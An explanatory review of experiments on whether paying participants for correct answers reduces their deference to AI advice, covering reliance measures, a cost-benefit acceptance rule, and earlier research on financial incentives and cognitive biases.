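# Does paying people for correct answers stop them deferring to AI? Incentives and accuracy in experiments

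## The question and how reliance is measured

When people make decisions with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the system usually recommends an answer and the person decides whether to use it. In experiments on this arrangement, participants answer questions, see or request an AI's answer, and submit their own answer. In many of these experiments some of the AI's answers are wrong, and people often accept the wrong ones without checking them, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022).

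One objection to reading much into this effect is that participants who accept a wrong answer may not have been fooled by it, but may simply not have cared enough to check. Most are members of the public who do the task for a small fee, which may be the same whatever they answer. If so, the effect should go away once participants have an accuracy incentive, meaning money that depends on whether their answer is correct.

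In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) worry that when an experiment asks participants to imagine a weighty decision, money may drive their behaviour more than the imagined decision does, because the platforms that supply participants attract them mainly with money. Some earlier researchers suggested that participants' motivation might explain their results. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat accepting wrong advice as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against how much a right answer matters to them. For example, people rarely pick a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

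The objection is much older than chatbots. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that offered no, low or high pay for performance. Researchers can test the objection by paying some participants for accuracy and not others. But the prediction that the effect would then "go away" is vague until someone defines what that means.

### How an advice experiment runs

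*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an experiment that follows the usual steps. The researchers recruited US residents on Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for money, and offered each of them £0.30. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in whether they had access to an AI and whether they had an accuracy incentive. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants with access could request the AI's answer to any question, which a language model had produced earlier. The researchers had chosen details that this model nearly always got wrong. Participants could also decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", which is called judgment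 suspension. In the groups with the incentive, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10, and declining left the payment unchanged. Two of the researchers scored the answers by hand.

Participants are assigned to groups at random, so a difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the AI, the pay or the two together.

Other experiments vary this plan, and some of the variations, such as whether participants have to ask for the advice, affect what pay can do. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the researcher Steven Shaw argues that a ready-made AI answer on the page is a poor substitute for a working chatbot that participants can open or ignore. Paying for accuracy can change how participants use the advice they see, and when the advice is optional, pay can also change how often they ask for it.

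Experiments also differ in whether participants answer once or twice. Many use what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which participants answer alone, see the advice, and may then revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which 20 used this sequence and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). The sequence lets researchers see each change of mind. Its drawback for studying incentives is that everyone has to produce an answer before seeing the AI's, which is work an indifferent participant would have skipped.

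Researchers also decide how often the AI errs. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a chatbot hidden instructions to answer a random selection of puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to the rest. This let them compare how the same person responded to good and bad advice, which isn't possible when the AI is almost always wrong.

### Kinds of pay

Flat pay is a fixed payment for taking part, regardless of the answers. A piece rate is a set sum for each correct answer, sometimes with a deduction for each wrong one. Tournament pay is a bonus only for the most accurate participants. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) compared flat pay, pay for individual performance and tournament pay within one price-estimation task. Many experiments combine flat pay with a piece rate or a tournament bonus,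 and the usual practice differs between research fields.

The stakes are the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer. In the film experiment, a right answer earned $0.10 and a wrong answer lost $0.10, so the stakes were $0.20 a question. Participants unsure whether to answer at all had less at stake, because declining saved them only the $0.10 loss. Over all six questions, accuracy pay could range from −$0.60 to $0.60.

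Under a piece rate without deductions, by contrast, participants lose no money by guessing wrong. In the standard condition of an image-labelling experiment, *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) paid £0.06 for each correct label on 30 images, up to £1.80, and nothing for a wrong one.

The stakes of each answer are harder to state in a tournament. Kaur and colleagues mention a study that gave bonuses to the two participants who made the most virtual money. Under such a rule, an answer affects a participant's pay only if it changes their rank, which they can't know while answering.

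### Deference, overreliance and underreliance

Deference here means giving the adviser's answer as one's own, whether or not it is right. The term is neutral, whereas "overreliance" and "underreliance" describe errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these two terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called too much use of automation "misuse" and too little "disuse".

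Researchers use "overreliance" in two senses. Vasconcelos and colleagues use it to mean agreeing with an AI that is wrong, while Holstein and colleagues use it to mean following the AI even where one's own judgment would have done better. The same answer can easily be overreliance in one sense but not the other. Suppose a participant would have answered a question wrongly alone, the AI is also wrong, and she submits a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis show that the oldest of the three scoring schemes in their review counts this as overreliance, while a newer one, which measures whether people can tell good advice from bad, excludes it.

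Underreliance means rejecting advice that would have led to a better result, as when a doctor dismisses an accurate diagnosis from an AI. That example comes from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which classifies advice as better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. The paper also treats some outcomes as benign.

The distinction matters because it is sensible to follow advice that is usually good. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a participant would get 60 right on her own, and nothing on the screen helps her tell good advice from bad. If she always follows the AI, she gets 90 right but accepts ten wrong answers, so she has overrelied ten times in the first sense. Yet rejecting any of the advice would, on average, have lowered her score.

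Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the common rule, "accept the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong", leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But applying the rule to their individual errors may show that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which would suggest they relied on it too much.

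Guo and colleagues solve this by separating two quantities. The first is how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare this with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A higher rate than the ideal is overreliance, and a lower one is underreliance. The second quantity is how well she chooses when to follow the AI. Two people can follow it equally often and score very differently, because one of them follows it on the right questions. The points or money a person forgoes by following the AI at the wrong rate are called "reliance loss", and those she forgoes by following it on the wrong occasions are called "discrimination loss". An accuracy incentive could reduce either loss without changing the other.

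Researchers who find that people defer to AI mostly accept that deferring can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they grant that it is "not inherently irrational". Marcoccia and colleagues call the rationality of following advice a central obstacle to studying reliance, so they chose questions that the AI would get wrong. This only partly removes the obstacle, because participants don't know that the advice is bad, and those who have had good experiences with chatbots have some reason to trust one here.

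### Three yardsticks

Suppose a researcher now pays half the participants for accuracy. There are at least three ways to judge whether the money has fixed the problem.

**The override rate** is the share of wrong advice that participants reject. If people defer to AI in experiments because little is at stake, this rate should rise steeply with pay. It is the most direct of the measures, but it is easy to misread. A participant can reject the AI's wrong answer and still give a wrong answer of her own. Participants can also raise the rate by rejecting all advice, so readers also need the rejection rate for correct advice. When advice is optional, researchers may count only the trials on which people asked for it, as Shaw and Nave do. If pay changes who asks, the paid and unpaid rates cover different people and questions.

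**The accuracy gap** is accuracy when the AI is right minus accuracy when it is wrong. A large gap means that answers track the AI. If participants ignored the AI entirely, the gap would be close to zero, given questions of equal difficulty. But zero is not the ideal, because even someone who uses the AI perfectly can have a large gap. A participant who would get half of the questions right alone, and who accepts all the good advice and keeps her own answer whenever the advice is bad, scores 100% when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong, a gap of 50 points.

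**The no-AI baseline** is how people behave without an adviser. Here the test is whether pay brings participants with an AI back to that level, either in their accuracy on questions where the AI is wrong or in how often they say "I don't know". Participants with and without the AI must be offered the same pay, since money may also change how people answer alone. The film experiment's four-group design meets this condition.

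An invented example shows how the three can give different results. Half of the participants receive flat pay and half receive a piece rate. In each half, some participants work without an AI, and the rest see an AI's answer to every question. The AI is right on half of the questions.

| | Flat pay | Piece rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no AI | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Correct, AI right | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
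| Correct, AI wrong | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Override rate | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Accuracy gap | 60 points | 60 points | none |
| Shortfall from the no-AI group with the same pay, AI wrong | 30 points | 30 points | none |

(The override rate is higher than accuracy on the same trials because in each group 10% of the answers reject the AI's error and make a different one.)

Whether pay "fixes" deference depends on how deference is measured, and in this table only the override rate changed. A researcher could fairly report that pay helps, since accuracy rose on every kind of trial, participants caught more of the AI's errors, and correct answers despite wrong advice rose from 20% to 30%. The same table also supports reporting that deference persists, because paid participants still gave the AI's wrong answer 60% of the time, their accuracy depended on the AI's as much as before, and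 wrong advice still left them 30 points less accurate than people who had no AI.

The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Pay helped the participants who used AI no more than it helped people who never saw an AI. But if the second researcher had compared the paid AI users with the *unpaid* no-AI group, the shortfall would have been 20 points instead of 30, and pay would seem to have cut it by a third.

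The example also separates the two quantities of Guo and colleagues, at least roughly. Under flat pay participants gave the AI's answer on 80% of the questions where it was right and 70% of those where it was wrong, or 75% overall. Under the piece rate the figures are 90% and 60%, which again make 75%. So pay left the amount of agreement with the AI where it was and improved the choice of occasions. (Some of that agreement would be people reaching the same answer alone, which an experiment that collects only final answers cannot show.)

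The choice of statistical model also affects how much reliance appears to change with pay. Marcoccia and colleagues use linear regression, which works in percentage points, and on that scale the gap in the table does not change. Shaw and Nave use logistic models, which work with odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Under flat pay the odds are 4 when the AI is right and 0.25 when it is wrong, a ratio of 16. Under the piece rate they are 9 and about 0.43, a ratio of 21, so on this scale the same participants depend on the AI more than under flat pay.

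## What costs and rewards predict

The objection that participants don't care enough to check the AI's answer is a claim about how they weigh effort against reward. A participant who works out her own answer spends effort and, if she is better at the task than the AI, raises her chance of being paid. If that increase is worth less to her than the effort, she takes the AI's answer. This comparison predicts how much pay should reduce deference and which kinds of deference pay should not affect.

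### The acceptance rule

The basic model comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020). They wanted to train AI systems to work well with people, so they needed to predict when a person would use a system's advice. In their model, a person sees the AI's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation, which takes no effort, or ignores it and makes the effort to solve the task herself. Holstein and colleagues later used the model to explain overreliance, and let the reward for a right answer vary.

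The model has five quantities:

- γ is the reward for a right answer.
- β is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ is the effort of solving the task, expressed in money.
- P_H is the person's chance of being right if she solves it.
- P_AI is the AI's chance of being right.

If she accepts, her expected payoff is P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI × (γ + β) − β. If she solves the task, it is P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The −β cancels when we compare the two, and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

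**Accept when P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).**

The sum γ + β is the stakes defined in the previous section. So she accepts unless her own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than her effort divided by the stakes.

Suppose a participant would be right 70% of the time alone and would give up 4 cents to avoid the effort. If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, the difference between them is 20 cents. Avoiding the effort is worth a fifth of that, so she accepts any AI that is right at least 50% of the time, which is 20 percentage points below her own accuracy. At one dollar each way, avoiding the effort is worth only a fiftieth of the difference, and the threshold rises to 68%.

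If the AI is instead right 60% of the time, and she gains ten cents for a right answer and loses ten for a wrong one, accepting its answer earns her 2 cents on average. Solving the problem herself earns 4 cents, but her effort offsets all of it, so she accepts. If she gains or loses a dollar instead, accepting earns 20 cents and solving earns 40 cents less 4 cents of effort, so she solves.

| Gain or loss per answer | Stakes | Effort as a share of stakes | She accepts an AI that is right at least |
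|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 4 cents | 100% | 0% of the time |
| 5 cents | 10 cents | 40% | 30% |
| 10 cents | 20 cents | 20% | 50% |
| 25 cents | 50 cents | 8% | 62% |
| $1 | $2 | 2% | 68% |
| $5 | $10 | 0.4% | 69.6% |

In the table, the threshold rises most at small bonuses. Going from 5 to 10 cents raises the threshold by 20 percentage points, while going from $1 to $5 raises it by less than two. An experiment that compares a decent bonus with a very large one could therefore show no difference even if the theory is right.

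Taken literally, the rule also implies that people on flat pay accept everything, because they have no stakes to justify any effort, which is surely too strong. Camerer and Hogarth point out that some people like mental effort and are especially likely to volunteer for experiments. Participants may also want to do well for its own sake. One way to include this is to count the satisfaction of being right as part of the stakes. Payment then has less effect on people who already care more about being right. If being right is worth 20 cents to our participant before anyone pays her, her threshold under flat pay is already 50%, and a further 20 cents of stakes raises it only to 60%.

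Holstein and colleagues emphasise that a rational person who knows every number in their model will still sometimes defer to an AI that is less accurate than she is. They call this a misalignment of incentives and propose a bonus for deciding alone. A researcher who scores only accuracy would consider her choice a mistake, but it may not be one for the participant, who saved effort that she valued more than the money.

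The effort cost is the hardest of these quantities to observe. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated something close to it by letting participants choose between doing a task alone for 100 credits and doing it with the AI for fewer credits, starting at 50. They adjusted the lower offer over several rounds based on each participant's choices. The difference between 100 credits and the final offer measures how much pay a participant would give up to do the task with the AI. These amounts predicted the general trends in overreliance, which is some evidence that people make this kind of trade-off.

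### Effort, skill and belief

As the stakes grow, the effort term shrinks towards zero and the rule becomes "accept if I believe the AI is more accurate than I am". A participant can act only on what she thinks the two probabilities are. If she thinks the AI is right 90% of the time when it is really right 10% of the time, she accepts its answers whether the stakes are ten cents each way, a dollar or a thousand dollars. Raising the stakes from ten cents to a dollar increases her average loss from 8 cents a question to 80 cents, but within the model it gives her no reason to act differently.

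Deference therefore has at least three sources, and pay affects them differently. In the table below, three participants use the same AI, which is right 60% of the time, and each has an effort cost of 4 cents.

| Source of deference | Her accuracy alone | Accuracy she expects of the AI | At 10 cents each way | At $1 each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | 70% | 60% | Accepts | Solves |
| Lack of skill | 40% | 60% | Accepts | Accepts |
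| Mistaken belief | 70% | 90% | Accepts | Accepts |

At low stakes, all three participants behave the same way. Higher pay raises the first participant's accuracy from 60% to 70%, so the objection about unmotivated participants is correct in that case. The second can't find the AI's errors and would do worse alone, so she has no better option than to rely on it. She accepts many wrong answers, but she isn't overrelying in the sense of ignoring a better judgment of her own. The third could do better alone but doesn't know it.

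An experiment that varies only pay can't distinguish the second participant from the third, since neither reacts to the change. A group that works without an AI would reveal their difference in skill. Telling participants how accurate the AI is would also help, though perhaps less than expected. If the third participant learns the true figure of 60%, she becomes identical to the first, but she still accepts the AI's answer at ten cents each way because she needs higher stakes as well as the information to change her behavior.

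Information also has to be specific enough to change what people believe about the answer they are given. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people treat false output from AI advisers, cites a study in which a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far people followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved both error checking and appropriate reliance in three domains.

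Mistaken beliefs about one's own accuracy also matter, because they can cause higher pay to reduce accuracy. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 95% of the time, and she correctly believes that the AI is right 85% of the time. At ten cents each way, her threshold for accepting the AI's answers is 75%, so she accepts them to save effort and gets 85% right. At a dollar each way, the threshold is 93%, so she overconfidently solves everything herself and gets 70% right.

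### When more effort produces better answers

The calculations so far treat a person's accuracy as fixed, so pay affects only whether she uses her own answer. But pay might also make her more accurate by making her think harder. If 8 cents' worth of effort instead of 4 would raise the unskilled participant's accuracy from 40% to 70%, gaining a dollar for a correct answer and losing a dollar for a wrong one would be enough to make her solve the task herself. She would then defer only to an AI that is right more than 66% of the time, and this one is right 60% of the time.

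Camerer and Hogarth offer a "capital-labor-production" framework for thinking about when this will happen. Labor is mental effort. Capital is what a person brings to the task, mainly know-how such as rules of thumb, formulas and trained skills. Production is what the task requires for a good result. Payment can increase labor, but the extra labor improves performance only if the person's capital suits the task.

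One of their examples is finding the cheapest route through a network of stops. A person can list every possible route and compare the costs, which takes a lot of effort. Someone who knows the trick of working backwards from the destination gets the same answer with much less. Pay may persuade the first person to finish the list, but if there are too many routes to list, only the trick will help, and offering money doesn't teach it.

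Camerer and Hogarth argue that useful capital of this kind builds up over days or years, so it is roughly fixed during an experiment that lasts perhaps one to three hours. Pay should do little on tasks so easy that nearly everyone already does well, or so hard that few participants have the capital they need. Stronger incentives may even make poorly equipped people perform worse, which Camerer and Hogarth compare to running too fast without stretching or coaching.

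The same distinction applies to errors in AI advice. Most people can catch a slip in a long addition by redoing the sum, though this is tedious. To notice that the AI has used the wrong statistical test, a participant needs to know which test is right. If the question is the colour of a uniform in a film she has never seen, effort won't help unless she can look it up. (Here she lacks a fact, whereas Camerer and Hogarth use "capital" mostly for know-how, but the consequence for pay is the same.) Finding that pay doesn't reduce deference on such a question therefore reveals little about motivation.

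This account also implies that short experiments are a limited guide to how incentives work in a job. An employee whose pay depends on catching an AI's errors can take a course, practise or ask colleagues. Camerer and Hogarth therefore warn that laboratory studies may understate the effect of incentives when people have time to build skill.

### When asking the AI takes effort

In the basic model, the AI's answer is already on the screen and accepting it takes no effort. A person using a real chatbot has to open it, type a question and read the reply. Bansal and colleagues note that their formula can account for this effort, since only the difference in effort between solving and accepting matters. But they assume that solving takes more effort than accepting, which is false when a person already has a hunch.

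Suppose her hunch takes no effort and is right half the time, while consulting the AI costs 2 cents of effort and she believes it is right 60% of the time. She should now consult the AI when P_AI is at least the accuracy of her hunch *plus* the cost of consulting divided by the stakes. Because the cost is added instead of subtracted, higher stakes lower the threshold, so paying her more for accuracy can increase her use of the AI. At 5 cents each way, the threshold is 70% and she goes with her hunch. At 20 cents each way, it is 55% and she consults the AI.

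She may also have the option of thinking hard, which costs 8 cents of effort and makes her right 70% of the time. Then her best choice changes twice as the stakes rise:

- below 20 cents, she gives her hunch;
- between 20 and 60 cents, she asks the AI;
- above 60 cents, she thinks hard.

The use of an optional AI can therefore rise with pay and then fall. A researcher who compared stakes of 10 and 40 cents would conclude that incentives encourage deference, while one who compared 40 cents with a dollar would conclude that they discourage it. A bad AI also lowers accuracy most in the middle range of pay. If the AI is actually right 10% of the time, raising the stakes from 10 to 40 cents lowers a participant's accuracy from 50% to 10%, because she wants to be accurate but overestimates the AI.

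### Answering or declining

Some experiments let participants decline to answer, which requires a second rule. A participant gains r for a right answer, loses l for a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by declining. If her chance of being right is p, answering earns her p × r − (1 − p) × l on average. This is better than declining when **p exceeds l/(l + r)**.

With equal gains and losses, as in the film experiment, she should answer when she is more than 50% sure. If wrong answers carry no penalty, she should always guess. If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, she should be at least 91% sure. Test designers have long used this logic. *No Special K!* (2007), a study of how people decide which answers to give on the SAT, an American college admission test, used a penalty of 0.25 in its low-incentive condition. If a right answer earns one point, the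 threshold for answering is 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess among five options is right.

The threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, whereas the acceptance rule depends on their sum. Raising both the reward and the penalty from ten cents to a dollar makes effort more worthwhile but leaves the threshold at 50%. Researchers who want more people to say "I don't know" would have to raise the penalty relative to the reward.

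An AI changes this decision by changing how sure people are. If a correct answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, a participant who is 30% sure of her own answer should decline to answer. If an AI then supplies an answer that she thinks is 80% likely to be right, she should give it, and she expects to earn 6 cents on average. If the AI is actually wrong nearly every time, she will lose an average of nearly 10 cents a question instead, and multiplying both amounts by ten doesn't change her choice.

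There is good evidence that people follow something like this rule when they answer from memory. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separate two steps. In the first, monitoring, a person judges how likely her best answer is to be right. In the second, control, she compares this judgment with a threshold, which is affected by pay, and either gives the answer or withholds it.

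They tested this on 71 students at the University of Haifa with 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence, without pay for accuracy. They then took the same test again and could skip questions. One group gained one shekel (about 50 US cents) for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, on a random sample of 15 questions. The other group gained one shekel for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong answer, on every question they answered.

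The harsher penalty made students more selective. They answered 26.9 questions on average, against 30.9 in the moderate group. After an adjustment for performance on the first test, 89% of their answers were right, against 81%. They also answered a smaller share of all questions correctly (39% against 45%), because they withheld some correct answers. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold from the answers given and withheld. The average threshold was 0.61 in the moderate group, where the formula gives 0.50, and 0.84 in the strict group, where the formula gives 0.91. A simple threshold accounted for 92% of the students' decisions.

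The students moved in the predicted direction, but less than the payoffs warranted. One reason may be that the researchers promised nobody would have to pay for losses, which made the tenfold penalty less of a deterrent than it looked. The estimates are also upper bounds, since a student who never used the ratings between, for example, 60% and 80% could have had a threshold anywhere in that range.

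Their second experiment is more relevant to wrong advice because it included questions that tend to produce confident errors, such as the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney. On these "deceptive" questions, the 30 students averaged 32% confidence but got only 12% right, and their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On ordinary questions they averaged 31% confidence and got 28% right, and their confidence was a good guide. Yet they relied on confidence to decide which answers to give on both kinds of question, with about the same threshold (0.63 and 0.68).

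A fluent wrong answer from an AI may leave people confident for a bad reason, as a deceptive question does. In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations, when confidence is unrelated to correctness, setting a stricter confidence threshold for answering means that more right and wrong answers are withheld, but the accuracy of the answers given stays the same.

People can also be cautious by giving a less precise answer instead of declining, and Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extend the account to this choice. Someone unsure of the exact colour of a uniform might say that it was dark, which is more likely to be true but less informative. Experiments that score answers only as right, wrong or declined can miss this kind of caution.

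### What the acceptance rule leaves out

Most importantly, the model leaves out checking. It assumes a person either accepts the AI's answer without looking at it or solves the whole task herself, but in practice she can look at the answer and test it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes checking as a third action with its own cost, and treats overreliance in a population as a shift from checking answers to accepting them unchecked.

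Checking weakens the earlier conclusion that a false belief survives any payment. Suppose a check costs 4 cents of effort and lets the participant find and correct any error. It is worth doing when the stakes, multiplied by the chance of an error as she sees it, exceed 4 cents. If the AI is wrong half the time and she knows it, stakes of just over 8 cents are enough. If she thinks it is wrong 10% of the time the stakes must exceed 40 cents, and if she thinks 2%, two dollars. Trust in the AI raises the price of her attention, but only complete certainty puts it out of reach. Once she does check, she may find errors and lower her opinion of the AI, so pay can correct a belief indirectly. (None of this helps if she wouldn't recognise an error when she saw one.)

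The model also assumes that people know the probabilities. Bansal and colleagues suppose that the AI displays a confidence score, that the score is accurate, and that the user believes it. In many experiments, participants see no score and have to guess how likely the AI is to be right. Bansal and colleagues also assume that a person is equally accurate on every task, although people usually know some subjects better than others. Holstein and colleagues add that people differ in their attitudes to risk and have biases that a sum of rewards and costs doesn't capture.

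*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models the time people spend checking AI drafts. In its model, a worker who expects less error checks less. But a worker with an accurate view of the AI would also check little if the stakes were low, as they plausibly are in an experiment. When participants don't check, their behaviour is therefore consistent with both overestimating the AI and having little at stake. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary the stakes or tell participants the AI's error rate.

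## Paying for accuracy without an adviser

If people accept an AI's wrong answers because little is at stake, paying people for accuracy should also reduce their mistakes when they work alone. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether it does. Economists usually pay participants for performance and expect better work, while many psychologists expect volunteers to try hard anyway. Their experiments involve no AI and mostly no advice, so they show which errors money can correct when trust in an adviser is not a factor.

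### Which tasks improve with pay

Money made no clear difference to average performance in most of the 74 experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed. When it did help, it was usually on tasks where attention and persistence improve performance, such as recalling items from memory, keeping track of past outcomes to predict the next one, and routine clerical work.

In one of these experiments, Libby and Lipe showed people a list of 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Some participants received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, and the five best also got $5 each. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, against 9.8 in the flat-pay group. But when participants had to pick out the items from a new list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. Extra effort helps people recall things much more than it helps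 them recognise things they have already seen.

Higher pay can also make people work harder without making them more accurate. In another experiment, participants heard four digits and repeated them back, adding 0 or 1 to each. Their pupils widened more when the pay was higher, a sign of mental effort, but they already got 88% right at low pay and did no better at high pay. Bidding with real money also didn't improve people's bids in a notoriously difficult problem about how much to bid for a company, because few people can work out the best bid however hard they try.

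In a few experiments, paying participants made them perform worse. Paid participants were slower to solve puzzles that require an unusual approach, perhaps because they worked harder at the usual one. When predicting which students had won honours, they tended to abandon a simple formula and did slightly worse with their own judgment. Camerer and Hogarth expect many of these results to be controversial and suggest that researchers try to replicate them.

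Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a modest payment for performance changed results more often than raising a modest payment to a high one. The acceptance rule in the previous section predicts this pattern, since small bonuses move its threshold most. However, they simply counted studies, which they had not sampled at random, and they note that a small study can easily miss a real effect.

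They also conjectured that no replicated study had shown people breaking a principle of rational choice at low stakes, in the way a specific psychological theory predicted, and then following the principle at high stakes. If true, this weakens the objection about unmotivated participants. But the experiments on reasoning errors had mostly compared no pay with small pay, so a critic could still reply that the sums were too small to matter.

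### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger sums with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some students could earn a standard laboratory bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings ($130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

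The students answered questions on four well-known biases:

- Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is. In one question, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people guess far higher.
- Anchoring means letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The researchers generated a number near 20 or near 80 from each student's phone number and year of birth. They asked whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then asked for an exact estimate.
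- The Wason selection task shows four cards and a rule such as "every card with an even number on one side is green on the other". The student must turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation. Many people check the green card, which can't break the rule, and leave out the brown one, which can.
- The Cognitive Reflection Test asks questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

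The base-rate and card tasks each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. In the intuitive card task, participants had to decide which drinkers in a bar to check for being underage.

Each student answered two questions on one bias for flat pay, then two questions on a different bias for one of the bonuses. The researchers assigned the size of the bonus at random, but everyone did the flat-pay part first. Comparing the two bonuses with each other is therefore sounder than comparing either one with flat pay.

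Students offered the large bonus took 39% longer per question than those offered the small one, so they evidently noticed the offer and believed it. The small bonus hardly changed response times compared with flat pay. The next table shows how much the large bonus improved the answers. Its last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest gain consistent with the data.

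| Task | Extra time with large bonus | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Card task, abstract | 30% | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Card task, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

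Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The large bonus did not weaken anchoring. With either bonus, raising the irrelevant number by ten raised the average estimate by about five.

Enke and colleagues told 68 forecasters, mostly researchers, how students had done under flat pay and asked them to predict how students would do with a small or large bonus. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one. They correctly predicted that the errors would persist, but they overestimated how much the bonuses would reduce them.

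Why did the Cognitive Reflection Test respond when the abstract tasks didn't? Enke and colleagues suggest that its wrong answers are fairly easy to disprove. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the two together cost 120, so anyone who checks the sum will find the mistake. A student who doesn't know how to combine the three figures in the cancer question has no such check, and rereading the question won't supply one. Across the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. (This is a correlation, and it may understate the value of time, since people also linger over questions they find hard.)

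Overconfidence may have played a part too, since people who already feel sure of an answer have little reason to look for another method, even when a right answer pays more. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated their confidence in their card-task answers at 6.2 on average, although only 14% of answers to the abstract version were correct. Their confidence barely changed with the bonus.

These results are evidence against the theory that people make such errors because they don't care. They are less conclusive for the intuitive versions, where the data can't rule out a gain as large as the one on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

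### Small gains on intuitive errors

Researchers have pooled studies of the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure the effect of pay on scores, and the results are disputed. In *Cognitive reflection test*, Branas Garza, Lenkei and Kujal (2019) combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries and found no significant effect. Most of this evidence comes from comparing studies that paid participants with studies that didn't, which may differ in many other ways.

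*Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) instead pooled experiments that compared paid and unpaid groups directly, and found that pay raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations across 2,836 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paid participant scored higher than about 58% of unpaid ones. The effect is close to the gain of 0.20 standard deviations that Enke and colleagues found when they multiplied the bonus by a hundred.

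Yechiam and Zeif then reanalysed the larger dataset. In *Behavioral economics enhancers*, Yechiam (2024) explains that the earlier null result appeared only in an analysis with many control variables, which also excluded about 17% of the sample because of missing values. Without the controls, the effect was 0.14. It rose to 0.20 when he and Zeif removed two studies whose "paid" groups had not strictly received money, and it was then similar with the controls. Yechiam is partly reviewing his own work, but the direct comparisons, which are the better evidence on this question, are consistent with his reanalysis.

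A similar effect appears for the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) pooled results from 3,276 participants and found an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Pay multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.40. If 20% of people would answer correctly without pay, about 26% would with it. Larger payments did not have larger effects.

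Single experiments disagree because the effect is so small. Yechiam calculates that only 17% of studies with 100 participants would detect an effect of 0.2 as statistically significant. Incentives could therefore have produced small improvements in many of the studies that Camerer and Hogarth counted as "no effect".

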